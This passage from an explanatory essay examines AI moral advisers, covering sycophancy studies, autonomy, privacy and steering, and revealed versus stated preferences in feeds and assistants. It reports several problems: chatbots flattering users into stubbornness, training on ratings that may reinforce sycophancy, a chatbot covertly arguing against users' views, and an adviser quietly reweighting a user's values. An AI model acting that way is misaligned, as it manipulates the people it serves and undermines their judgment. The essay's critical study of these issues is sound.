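Cheng and colleagues then tested how this affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

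In the live conversations, people whose chatbot took their side rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to apologize, improve the situation or change their own behavior. In the imagined conflicts, the reductions were 21% and 28%. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and 75% of those the chatbot had criticized apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had supported. The letters are closer to actual behavior than the ratings are, but the researchers did not follow up to see whether participants made up with the other person.

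The experiments had no neutral condition because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. Still, people who were told they had behaved badly were more willing to make amends than people who were told they had behaved well. Although the study was about flattery, this is some of the best evidence here that an AI system can usefully point out a moral failing.

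People preferred the chatbot that took their side. They trusted it 6 to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. This gives companies a reason to keep their chatbots agreeable. Training may also make chatbots more agreeable, because developers use people's ratings of answers to improve their models. Fortune (2026) cites a 2024 paper in which Anthropic's researchers concluded that sycophancy probably comes partly from people's preference for sycophantic answers. People may come to favor assistants that never mention the gap, just as they avoid looking at their bank balance.

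In these experiments, making the reply sound more neutral and less friendly did not reduce its effect on people's judgments, and neither did telling them that it came from an AI system rather than a person. Cheng and colleagues make two recommendations that their experiments did not test: that developers train models for users' long-term good instead of their immediate approval, and that regulators consider requiring tests for sycophancy before release.

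Making chatbots more critical could also go wrong. In the imagined conflicts, the critical reply matched many readers' verdict. But in the live conversations, the chatbot criticized people after hearing only their side of a real dispute, so some of those who became more willing to apologize may have had little to apologize for. An assistant that has 26 receipts and no record of the fractions could likewise criticize the father on partial information.

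## Would such AI feedback respect people's autonomy?

An AI system could accurately describe the gap between someone's values and behavior and still weaken their autonomy, or their ability to live by their own values and reasons. Whether it does depends partly on what makes a value someone's own. Some philosophers look at whether people endorse what motivates them, while others also ask whether people have the skills and independence to judge for themselves.

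### Endorsement and independence

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. His unwilling addict craves a drug and wishes he didn't, so when he gives in, he acts on a motive he rejects. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad of it. Frankfurt thought only the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will. Gerald Dworkin applied a similar idea to autonomy. In his view, autonomous people can step back from their desires and values, then accept them or try to change them.

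An accountant might say that her family comes first but work late most evenings. If she has thought about this and stands behind it, perhaps because the overtime pays for her son's speech therapy, she is as autonomous as a colleague who leaves at five. But she can't endorse or reject a pattern she hasn't noticed. If she believes she works late about twice a week, learning that she did so on 19 of the last 22 weekdays lets her consider whether she stands behind it.

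Endorsing a choice isn't enough to make it autonomous, though, because other people can manipulate someone into endorsing it. A woman whose husband has told her for ten years that decent mothers stay at home may sincerely endorse giving up her job. Dworkin therefore also required "procedural independence", meaning that people reach their endorsements without manipulation or deception. Others add skills such as imagining alternatives, weighing reasons and resisting pressure. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, requires people to identify with their values after thinking about them, and to have enough confidence and self-control to act on them.

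Feedback on a gap can give the accountant more to reflect on while making her worse at reflecting. Suppose an assistant tells her every Friday how she has fallen short and what to do about it. After a year, she may sincerely agree with everything it said. But she may also have stopped asking herself how the week went, or become so anxious about the Friday message that she accepts any suggestion just to be done with it. Her agreement alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the feedback has helped her think for herself.

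### Who sets the standard?

AI moral advisers are systems meant to help people make better moral decisions. Proposals for them differ mainly in who decides what counts as better. Most exist only as designs, and Berber (2025), in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, knew of no tool developed specifically for this purpose.

In a design that Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen published in 2015, the user sets the standard. *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (Klincewicz, 2016) quotes their description. The program lists values, such as helping others, obeying the law and family relationships, and the user gives each one a weight between 0 and 1. For each value, the program scores possible actions from −1 (fully compromises it) to 1 (fully upholds it), and adjusts the scores by the user's weights.

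Suppose the accountant gives family a weight of 1 and her commitments to clients a weight of 0.5. Going home at six scores 1 for family and −0.5 for commitments, while staying late scores −0.5 and 1. If the program adds up the weighted scores, going home gets 0.75 (1 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5) and staying late gets 0 (−0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.5), so it advises her to go home.

But Klincewicz adds that the program could adjust the weights to fit what the user does. After a winter of late evenings, it might have lowered family to 0.4 and raised commitments to 1. Going home would now score −0.1 and staying late 0.8, so the program would advise staying. The gap would have disappeared from its calculations without the accountant deciding anything.

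Alberto Giubilini and Savulescu proposed a related adviser in 2018. As Berber describes it, users choose a version that matches their values, and the program recommends what a fully informed and impartial observer with those values would do. It might tell someone who cares about animal welfare which eggs to buy.

Lara objects that both designs leave users too little to do. Once users have entered their values, they only have to accept or reject the advice, and they can accept it without understanding how it follows from those values. In 2020, Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a "Socratic" assistant that gives no verdicts. It would ask users for their reasons, then check whether those reasons were clear, logical and consistent with the facts. It might ask the accountant what she means by "first", and whether a surgeon who works nights puts her own family second.

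Even this design isn't fully neutral, since something has to determine which questions the assistant asks. Berber doubts that it would change much behavior, because many people would lack the patience for it. Lara concedes that Socrates had the same trouble. In one of Plato's dialogues, Euthyphro breaks off his conversation with Socrates because he is in a hurry.

In a more recent proposal, the program works out the user's values from a record of her life. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical system called iSAGE, a language model adapted to one person. It would learn from writings and conversations the user selects, and perhaps also from email, financial data and fitness trackers. It would describe what someone with her history seems to value, with a confidence estimate and an explanation.

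In the example given for iSAGE, Alex cares about her family but sees less of them since starting a demanding job. iSAGE would notice from her calendar and email that her visits were becoming less frequent, and suggest video calls before her business trips. It would also tell her that over the past year she had given her career more priority relative to her family, and leave her to judge whether she wanted that. Savulescu and Maslen's program could make the same adjustment without telling Alex, whereas iSAGE would give her a chance to object.

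These designs suit different needs. *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) distinguishes three ways people may want to improve. They may fail to do what they know they should, be unsure what their values require in a particular case, or doubt the values themselves. If the accountant knows she should go home but keeps staying late, a reminder like Alex's could help. If she can't tell whether earning money for her son's therapy counts as putting family first, she might want Savulescu and Maslen's kind of advice. And if she doubts whether family should come first at all, Socratic questions would suit her best, because a message that she is falling short would assume that it should.

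### Steering by selection

The accountant probably has dozens of gaps between her values and her behavior. She may also believe in exercise, old friendships and giving to charity, and neglect all three. An assistant that mentions only her family evenings will push her toward family over her other values, even if every message is accurate. Rokeach's experimenter did much the same by discussing only two of the 18 values his students had ranked.

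O'Neill and colleagues doubt that any design can remove this influence. Somebody has to choose which information a system presents and in what order, and users can't inspect most of these choices. A user therefore can't easily tell whether the system is promoting her values or its designers'. Lara adds that a system that learns from a user's past behavior could keep adjusting what it shows her, which would make its influence stronger and harder to notice.

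Feedback also steers people by implying who is responsible for a problem. Suppose the accountant works late because her firm has not replaced two colleagues who left in the spring. A message about her evenings would present a staffing problem as a flaw in her character. Giubilini and colleagues mention a similar objection, that advisers like iSAGE could make moral improvement a private task and distract people from its social causes.

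AI systems can be very persuasive when they argue for something. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Hidden influence may be weaker than many people fear. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

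This is reassuring about slow, secret drift, but an adviser that discusses the gaps between a person's values and behavior would usually do so openly. Openness makes persuasion easier to defend, since the person knows what is happening and can argue back. But if the accountant changes her mind after a frank conversation, we can't tell from the size of the change whether she heard a good reason or faced more arguments than she could check in an evening.

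The experiment also concerned an economic policy, and people's opinions about their own lives may be harder or easier to change. The accountant knows more about her family than most people know about economics, which could make her harder to sway. But the chatbot in the experiment argued against what people believed, while an adviser that chose among her real values would be using beliefs she already held, so she might resist it less.

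In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) responds to worries about steering by pointing out that an adviser with no influence would be useless, and that advertisers, political campaigns and friends already steer people. Lang suggests that advisers influence people as little as possible by default, for example by sticking to factual statements in neutral language, and that users could choose a stronger style.

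The comparison with advertising is not very reassuring, because people know that an advertiser wants their money and can discount its message. They have less reason to be on guard against an adviser that claims to speak for their own values. A better safeguard would be to let the accountant choose which values the assistant follows and see every gap it found, including any it left out of its feedback. The assistant would still choose which gaps to mention, but she could ask about the others.

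### Bad values and old values

An adviser that follows the user's values will also follow bad ones, and acting on them consistently doesn't make them any better. Klincewicz imagines John, a white American who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person and doesn't report it. John gives fairness the maximum weight in Savulescu and Maslen's program, and it advises him to report the officer. He ignores the advice because he thinks Chinese people don't count in such situations. The program correctly compares his conduct with his stated values, but his prejudice lets him dismiss the result.

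Klincewicz would instead have the program argue with John, using moral theories that don't depend on what he already values. Klincewicz hopes it would persuade people whom other humans can't, partly because people sometimes trust machines more than they should. That might make John behave better but reduce his autonomy. If he drops a prejudice because he overrates computers, his beliefs improve, but he hasn't reached them by his own judgment.

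Another option, which Lang suggests, is that advisers could refuse to help with views far outside the moral mainstream, as commercial chatbots already refuse some requests. Berber thinks that forbidding certain values would restrict users' autonomy. But a man whose adviser won't help him be cruel can still be cruel without it, so refusing interferes with him much less than secretly trying to change his mind. Values that are shallow or selfish but not monstrous are harder to deal with. Lang hopes that close questioning would weaken these too, but John's case suggests that people can answer questions with excuses.

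Good values can also go out of date, which Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. Lang's adviser models both who users are and who they hope to become, and tries to bring them closer to that ideal. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat a meat dish offered by a generous host. The adviser reminds him of his vegetarian ideal, and he replies that this isn't who he wants to be. The model of his ideal may have been wrong from the start, he may have changed his mind, or he may be making an excuse because the food smells good.

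An adviser that always accepts his explanations will accept any excuse, but one that never does will hold him to values he has outgrown. The accountant could face the same problem if she told her assistant when her son was a baby that family came first, and he is now 16 and out most evenings.

Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user exchange reasons before the adviser changes its model. The user has to show only that his values have really changed, not that his new value is a good one. A sudden, large and unexplained change requires more explanation than a small one. According to Lang, feeling that one has betrayed oneself suggests an excuse, while feeling distant from the old value suggests a real change. If the evidence remains unclear, the adviser should leave its model unchanged for now.

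Feelings may be a poor guide here. Lang acknowledges that Huck Finn felt guilty about doing the right thing. People can also fall short of their values without feeling much discomfort, as the French study of environmental lapses suggested.

It is also odd to have to convince software that one has changed one's mind. Lang stresses that the adviser would not veto or coerce anyone, but as long as it keeps its old model of the user, its advice will push her toward being a person she no longer wants to be. A friend can say "That doesn't sound like you" without having the power to decide the matter. An adviser could do the same by recording its doubts and then accepting the user's answer. Some excuses would get through, but that seems reasonable if it lets people decide what they value.

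### Obedience and lost practice

A user who has every right to reject advice may still stop exercising that right. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) distinguishes between learning from an authority and learning from a source of inspiration. In one of its examples, Rahij notices that it is raining. He can tell Sonja, who takes his word for it, or he can point to the window so that she sees the rain herself. She learns the same thing either way, but her knowledge depends on trusting him only in the first case.

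Landes and colleagues think that, at least on moral questions, AI advisers should point things out to people rather than tell them what to do. People who merely follow moral advice may do the right thing without understanding why, so they won't know what to do when the situation changes. They also leave moral thinking to the rest of their community and miss the practice that builds good character.

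O'Neill and colleagues give the example of Flora, who is unsure whether to eat the chicken her grandmother has lovingly cooked. If Flora eats it only because an assistant told her to, she hasn't recognized that refusing might hurt her grandmother, so she will need to ask again the next time someone cooks for her.

Deferring to an assistant is not always a problem. If the accountant trusts its count of her late evenings, she gives up no more autonomy than someone who trusts a clock, but she gives up more if she also lets it decide that the count is too high. Feedback about a gap often combines a fact with a judgment, and an assistant can give the fact without the judgment.

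Lara and Deckers's questions are worded to avoid verdicts, but Landes and colleagues point out that "Are you sure you want to order steak?" still implies one. They also argue that, however the questions are worded, users have to take the adviser seriously enough to think about them, but not so seriously that they simply look for the answer they think is expected. The study of ASPECT couldn't separate learning from deference, which shows how hard it would be to tell which of these users are doing.

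People's moral skills may also fade if they rarely use them. Landes and colleagues compare this to satellite navigation, which can make people worse at finding their own way. If the accountant's assistant always notices when her son is having a bad week, she may get worse at noticing. She would then be more likely to miss his bad weeks if the service shut down. Her son might also reasonably want her to notice without a prompt.

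Berber replies that an adviser could also teach. Part of understanding a value is seeing what it requires in practice, and someone who has seen this many times may get better at working it out alone. She may also begin to question the value. Berber concludes that an adviser could weaken or strengthen this skill. The comparison with navigation doesn't show which is more likely, since remembering a route is quite different from noticing that a teenager is unhappy. The tests of AI coaches described earlier lasted weeks at most, which is too short to reveal either effect.

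How often an assistant gives feedback may matter a good deal. Reminders can have some effect even after they stop, as the home energy letters did. But judging when a client can wait is a skill, not a habit like turning off lights. An assistant that prompted the accountant every week at first and then once a season would give her more chances to practice that skill on her own than one that kept prompting her every week.

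### Who else learns about the gap?

To find gaps, an assistant needs information about what a person values and how they fail, which few people would give a stranger. O'Neill and colleagues list employers, landlords, divorce lawyers and the police among those who might want it. A person might also want to know whether their fiancée secretly thinks occasional cheating is fine. The accountant's record of missed evenings could become evidence in a custody dispute, even though she collected it to be a better mother.

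The data also includes people who never agreed to use the system. Her calendar and messages contain her son's appointments and her husband's complaints. O'Neill and colleagues add that users' data can help others predict the moral views of people who don't use such systems.

Giubilini and colleagues suggest storing the model on the user's own device, so that the data never reaches a company. This would remove much of the risk, but a court could still demand the device, a husband could still guess the password, and the accountant's family still wouldn't have consented. The simplest protection is to collect less data. To count her late evenings, the accountant only needs to press a button when she gets home. She asked about only one gap, so an assistant doesn't need to read all her messages, even if doing so might reveal others.

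The company that runs the assistant may also gain from her guilt. If it charges monthly, it loses revenue when a customer closes her gap and leaves. It could also pair a message about missed dinners with an offer for a family meal kit, and buying the kit could ease her conscience whether or not she came home to cook it.

This objection rests on incentives rather than documented cases, and companies have incentives both for and against making users feel guilty. In the research on sycophancy described earlier, people preferred chatbots that took their side, so an assistant that constantly made users feel guilty would probably lose many of them. Alternating between guilt and reassurance may be more profitable, and users would find it harder to recognize. A company could address much of the worry by charging a flat fee and banning advertisements and offers from any message about a gap. It could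 also judge the feature by whether users still think it helped them after they have stopped using it, since otherwise it has little incentive to let them leave.

### One user, three designs

These objections suggest four conditions for feedback that respects autonomy. The user should have agreed to receive it, and she should set the standard for what counts as falling short. She should also be able to see and correct the data, and to stop the feedback at any time without penalty. Three versions of the accountant's assistant illustrate how these conditions apply.

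In the first version, the company has switched on a feature that looks for gaps between her stated values and her behavior. It infers from an old message to her sister that family comes first. One Thursday night she reads: "You say your family comes first, but you chose work on 19 evenings this month." On four of those evenings, she was answering email in the stands at her son's swimming practice. She can't correct this, and she can turn the feature off only by giving up the assistant's calendar too.

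The assistant is also guessing when it says she "chose", since it doesn't account for her two missing colleagues. She may decide that the assistant is stupid, which would let her dismiss the parts of the message that are true. Or she may accept the message and give up. Giubilini and colleagues worry that an environmentalist who learns he has fallen far short of his ideals might abandon the cause. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that pointing out such inconsistencies too often could lead people to lower their standards.

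In the second version, she has signed up for a monthly summary that reads, "You worked after 6 p.m. on 19 of 22 weekdays." She removes the four swimming practices from the list of dates below it. She can cancel the summary with one tap. It makes no judgment about her, and she can decide what to make of the number, but somebody else chose what to measure. Only weekdays after six count, so a Saturday spent repairing bicycles with her son doesn't appear.

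In the third version, she writes the question herself: "Every Friday, ask me how many evenings I had dinner with my son, and whether that was enough." The assistant asks it and records her answer. She can reword or delete the question at any time. Because she supplies the number, the assistant doesn't need to read her messages.

| Condition | Accusation | Neutral report | Question she asked for |
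|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | No, the company switched it on | Yes | Yes |
| Control over the standard | No, the assistant inferred it | Partly, she judges the number but didn't choose the measure | Yes |
| Right to contest the data | No | Yes, she can correct the list | Yes, she supplies the data |
| Easy exit | No, she would lose her calendar | Yes | Yes |

How gently feedback is worded doesn't determine whether it meets the four conditions. A user who likes blunt coaching could ask for the accusation, write it herself and be free to cancel it, which would meet all four. A company could also switch on a gentle question without asking users and use their answers to sell meal kits, which would not.

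The question she requested respects her autonomy best, but it is also the easiest to dodge. On a Friday night, she may remember three dinners when there was only one, or decide that one was enough because the week was busy. The neutral report would make this harder. She could combine the two by having the assistant show her the corrected count and then ask her question, so that she has an accurate number and still judges for herself.

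She could also give the question an end date. Her son may have left for college by next autumn, and a question she wrote when he was 16 would then no longer fit her life. If the assistant dropped the question after six months unless she renewed it, she would have to decide whether she still wanted to hear it.

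## Should a system follow what people do or what they say they want?

An assistant could learn what the accountant wants by asking her or by observing her behavior. When asked, she says that her family comes first, but she worked late on 19 of 22 weekdays, so an assistant that relied only on her behavior may infer that she prefers work. Most commercial software relies on behavior. A video app, for example, seldom asks people whether they want another video, because it already records whether they play one.

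Behavior and stated preferences are unreliable in different situations. People choose things they regret, and they also misdescribe what they want and why. A system that always relies on just one of them will therefore serve some users badly. Some researchers also doubt that there is always a right answer.

### The case for watching

Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than words. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) gives the usual reason, which is that behavior has real consequences and what people say about themselves mostly doesn't. A man loses nothing by saying he would pay $40 a month for local news, but if he does pay, he gives up $40 he could have spent on something else. Choices also show how much of one thing a person will give up for another. The accountant can say that her son and her clients both matter, but at six o'clock she has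 to choose between them.

Following people's choices also protects them from anyone who claims to know what they really want. An employer or a government could use that claim to justify a lot of interference. Beshears and colleagues think choices are often a misleading guide to what people want, but say they would choose consumer autonomy over government paternalism "without hesitation" if those were the only options.

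However, we can't tell why someone made a choice just by observing it. Sapkota and colleagues, who built the program that infers life goals from screenshots, give the example of someone who researches a distant city, updates a budget and texts a partner about schools. They may want a stable home for a growing family, or to leave a community where they no longer belong. More screenshots may not reveal which goal they have, so the program lets people correct the goals it infers.

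### Five situations in which choices mislead

Beshears and colleagues compare revealed preferences with what they call normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. Normative preferences are close to endorsed preferences, but someone can endorse a choice that goes against her own interests, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. Beshears and colleagues list five conditions under which people's choices tend to differ from what is good for them.

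Behavior can be a poor guide to what people want when they choose passively, accepting whatever happens if they do nothing. At four companies where employees had to sign up for a retirement plan, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan at the same point. The new default is very unlikely to have changed workers' views about retirement that much.

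Complexity also distorts choices. In one study of retirement plans, each ten extra funds on the menu was associated with a drop of 1.5 to 2 percentage points in the share of employees who joined. So does inexperience. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee once cuts the chance of paying it the next month by a third. They seem to be learning to avoid a mistake, so their early fees don't show that they like paying late. Marketing can also mislead people. Fees for funds that track the same stock index differ by a factor of ten, which Beshears and colleagues partly attribute to branding.

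The fifth condition is a delay between effort and benefit. Suppose a task takes 4 units of effort on the day a woman does it and brings 6 units of benefit the next day, and she gives anything that isn't immediate half weight. A week ahead, both are in the future, so the task is worth −2 + 3 = 1 and she plans to do it. On the day, the effort counts in full and the task is worth −4 + 3 = −1, so she puts it off. She will plan it every week and never do it. Her choices reveal opposite preferences depending on when she makes them.

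Most of these conditions apply to a video app. The next video starts by itself, nobody outside the company can see how the feed ranks thousands of posts, and advertisers pay for much of it. The fun is immediate, while the tiredness from lost sleep comes the next morning. Inexperience applies less, since heavy users have had plenty of practice.

What people say can reveal goals that a model based only on their behavior would miss. Beshears and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the past year while trying to. At one company, two thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, and almost none did. Researchers can also ask people about a choice when there is no behavior to observe, such as four hours before dinner.

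Beshears and colleagues therefore treat what people say as one of six imperfect sources of evidence. The others are models that estimate and subtract people's biases, choices made without a default, the choices of experienced people, averages across many people, and the choices of people who know the subject well. They suggest that governments should give advice only when these measures tend to agree, and should leave people free to ignore it. An AI adviser could follow the same rule. For a smoker who says she wants to quit and has already tried twice, most of the evidence is consistent. The accountant says that family comes first, but she also accepts the overtime that pays for her son's therapy, so an adviser would have little basis for telling her what she really prefers.

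### Is there a true preference to find?

All of this assumes that people have a true preference, even if their choices hide it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) dispute this in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that economists who try to remove the errors from people's choices treat each person as having a perfectly rational agent inside, whose wishes are hidden by the person's psychology. In their view, psychology gives no reason to believe that such an agent exists.

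In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Being told that a mug is already yours is a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, so the gap seems irrational. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Infante and colleagues also imagine a man called Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They then give him Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all the information ever published. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit is, but there is no formula for how many units of health a unit of pleasure is worth. If his reasons don't favor either option, he makes no mistake by taking the one displayed more prominently.

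Defenders reply that they don't need to assume an inner rational agent. If a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it and regrets every binge, her own attitudes give her a reason to avoid the next one. This argument is convincing for her and for smokers who have wanted to quit for years, but less so in the mug case, where nothing else the students believe favors either price. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that some choices are clear mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. The critique therefore shows that an adviser can't assume a person has a true preference, but not that true preferences never exist.

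When the father decides after some thought to cook three nights a week, he may be forming a preference rather than uncovering one he already had. The decision can still be a good one for him to live by. But if reflection partly creates an endorsed preference, whoever frames the questions helps shape that preference.

*Debiasing or regularisation?* (Sugden, 2022) describes a more modest reason to adjust people's preferences. Health officials sometimes have to divide a budget using surveys in which people's answers conflict. The officials need a consistent set of values to justify their decisions, and they can adjust the answers to get one. The adjustment meets the officials' need for consistency but doesn't show that anyone answered wrongly. An assistant that has to decide whether to keep Thursday evening free is in a similar position. It could tell the accountant which preference it has assumed,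 without claiming to know what she really wants.

### Two selves and one feed

A company that only wanted its users to be happy could still harm them by relying on their choices. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host. A guest finishes a bowl of potato chips and the host kindly refills it, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right.

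Kleinberg and colleagues' model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, who share control of a session. The user sees a series of items, such as videos. Each item has a probability *p*, which they call "moreishness", of hooking the impulsive self. If it does, the impulsive self goes straight on to the next item. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability *q*. Each item also takes time the user could have spent on something else, which would have been worth *W*. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, taking into account how the impulsive self will behave.

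A session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each one brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. The unwanted part lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items, and each one costs *W* and brings nothing. Adding the two parts together gives:

Expected welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected welfare is negative, the reflective self stays away and the session length is zero. Suppose *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, so the user wants to watch five videos. The table shows what happens as the company makes the videos more moreish but changes nothing else.

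| Chance that a video hooks the user (*p*) | Videos watched | Unwanted videos | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.909 (10/11) | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the company raises *p*, sessions get three times as long, but every extra video is unwanted and lowers the user's welfare by 1 unit. The change looks like success to the company because it can count videos but can't observe welfare. Sessions are longest at the point where the user gains nothing from the app, and if the company raises *p* any further, the user suddenly quits.

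Longer sessions can also mean that the user is better off. If the videos held the reflective self's interest better, so that *q* rose to 0.9 while *p* stayed at zero, the user would watch ten videos and her welfare would double to 20. The company can't tell from session length alone which kind of change it has made.

Removing temptation isn't always best either, because gripping videos may also be more enjoyable. If *v* rose steadily from 3 to 4 as *p* went from 0 to 1, welfare would peak when *p* was about 0.55. Engagement can be misleading even when nobody is tempted. For example, someone may spend an hour watching repair videos when one good clip would have shown them how to fix the tap in five minutes.

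Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies ask users how long they want to spend on an app and compare the answers with how long they actually spend. In their model, the difference measures how moreish the content is. But they warn against simply minimizing this difference, because someone who never opens the app has no unwanted use but gets nothing from the app either.

The model shows that maximizing engagement can harm people, but not how often it does. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, which Infante and colleagues would question. They point out that slow, deliberate thinking evolved later than automatic thinking and partly depends on it, so it may not be able to form a complete set of preferences alone. For example, a tired parent who enjoys an hour of silly videos may have no reflective preference against watching them.

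### What Twitter's users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets people got from an engagement-based feed with the tweets they said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, such as by replying, sharing or lingering. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

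Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest tweets, a very small difference. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those tweets expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations) and left readers angrier (0.37). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. The algorithm was therefore better than the chronological feed when judged by behavior, but users said they preferred the chronological feed for political tweets.

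These differences in what people wanted are small, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. A quick yes or no after each tweet is also a stated preference, and a person might not endorse it after thinking about it. Someone might say no to an upsetting report about a war and still believe she ought to read it.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted from the roughly 20 they had rated. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the algorithm's feed. But they were less partisan almost entirely because fewer came from the other political side, and hostility toward that side was about as common as in the algorithm's feed. A feed that follows stated preferences could therefore be more pleasant and more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties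 between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile ones, the simulated feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided. Nobody used either simulated feed, however, so the study can't show how people would react to them.

In 2025, Akaash Kolluri and colleagues described Alexandria, a browser extension that re-ranks a person's feed on X (formerly Twitter) by values the person picks from a list of 78. They found that people wanted different things from their feeds and used the long list. This shows that a feed can follow stated values, but not that people are better off months later.

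Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested the effects of re-ranking more directly in a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users, also published in 2025. They raised or lowered the ranking of posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or democratic norms. This changed users' feelings toward the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. But the researchers chose which posts to move, so the experiment shows that ranking affects people without testing whether a feed that follows their own values helps them.

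### When people misjudge their own reasons

Choices can mislead a system, but so can the preferences people enter on a settings page. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 write 16 imaginary work emails that varied in urgency, the effort needed to answer them, the importance of the sender and whether the request was routine. Fifty people each compared 15 pairs of emails and chose the email in each pair for which they would rather have an AI system draft the reply. Afterward, they ranked the four features by how much each had mattered.

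On average, people ranked urgency first. But across the 16 emails, the correlation with how often people wanted help was about zero for urgency and 0.597 for effort. A rule based on people's rankings predicted 57.7% of the 750 choices, compared with 58.9% for a rule that weighted all four features equally and 61.3% for one based on their pattern of choices.

About 20% of the explanations people gave right after each choice mentioned urgency, compared with 66% in the survey at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that people remember urgent emails because those emails are stressful, and that wanting help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard work. People may have been forming a more respectable account of their own motives as they went along.

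The study overstates this result by calling it a complete inversion of people's preferences. People ranked urgency and effort almost equally, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18, but the rule based on their rankings gave urgency a weight of 40% and effort only 30%. The rule based on behavior also had an advantage, because its weights came from the same choices it then had to predict. With only 16 emails, a correlation near zero can't rule out a moderate effect of urgency. And the "behavior" consisted of choices between imaginary emails, with no real work at stake.

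Even with these limits, the study is a reason not to assume that what people say about themselves is true. But it tested whether people know what drives their choices, not whether they know what they value. A manager may wrongly believe that deadlines determine when she asks for help, and still sincerely want them to, because she would rather write the difficult letters herself. An assistant that learned from her choices would keep offering to write those letters.

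### Should AI systems aim at preferences at all?

Some researchers think that preferences of any kind are the wrong target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton criticize a common way of trying to make AI systems act in line with human values, which is to represent a person's values as a ranking of outcomes and build systems that satisfy it.

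They object that a ranking leaves out too much. It might record that the accountant prefers dinner at home to another hour of work, but not whether she goes home out of love, duty or guilt. An adviser would need to know this to help her when her circumstances change. They also argue that some values have no common measure. As with Joe's cake and fruit, there may be no fact about how many hours with clients are worth one dinner.

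They add that a person can be rational without ranking everything consistently, though the standard theory of rational choice requires it, and that someone whose rankings are consistent may still have cruel preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone affected should have a say in those standards. We already judge people in many roles this way. A good tutor doesn't write a pupil's essay, even if the pupil asks and would choose that tutor again. Such standards could also address sycophancy. Users prefer chatbots that take their side, so a system that follows their preferences will flatter them. A standard for advisers could require honesty instead.

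This proposal works in some cases where following preferences works badly, but it also has difficulties. Somebody has to decide who takes part in the negotiation, and the majority could impose its idea of a good life on everyone else. A reasonable standard for a personal assistant would also require it to help users get what they want, within limits, so the assistant would still have to decide whether to go by what the accountant says or what she does.

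### Thirty minutes or two hours?

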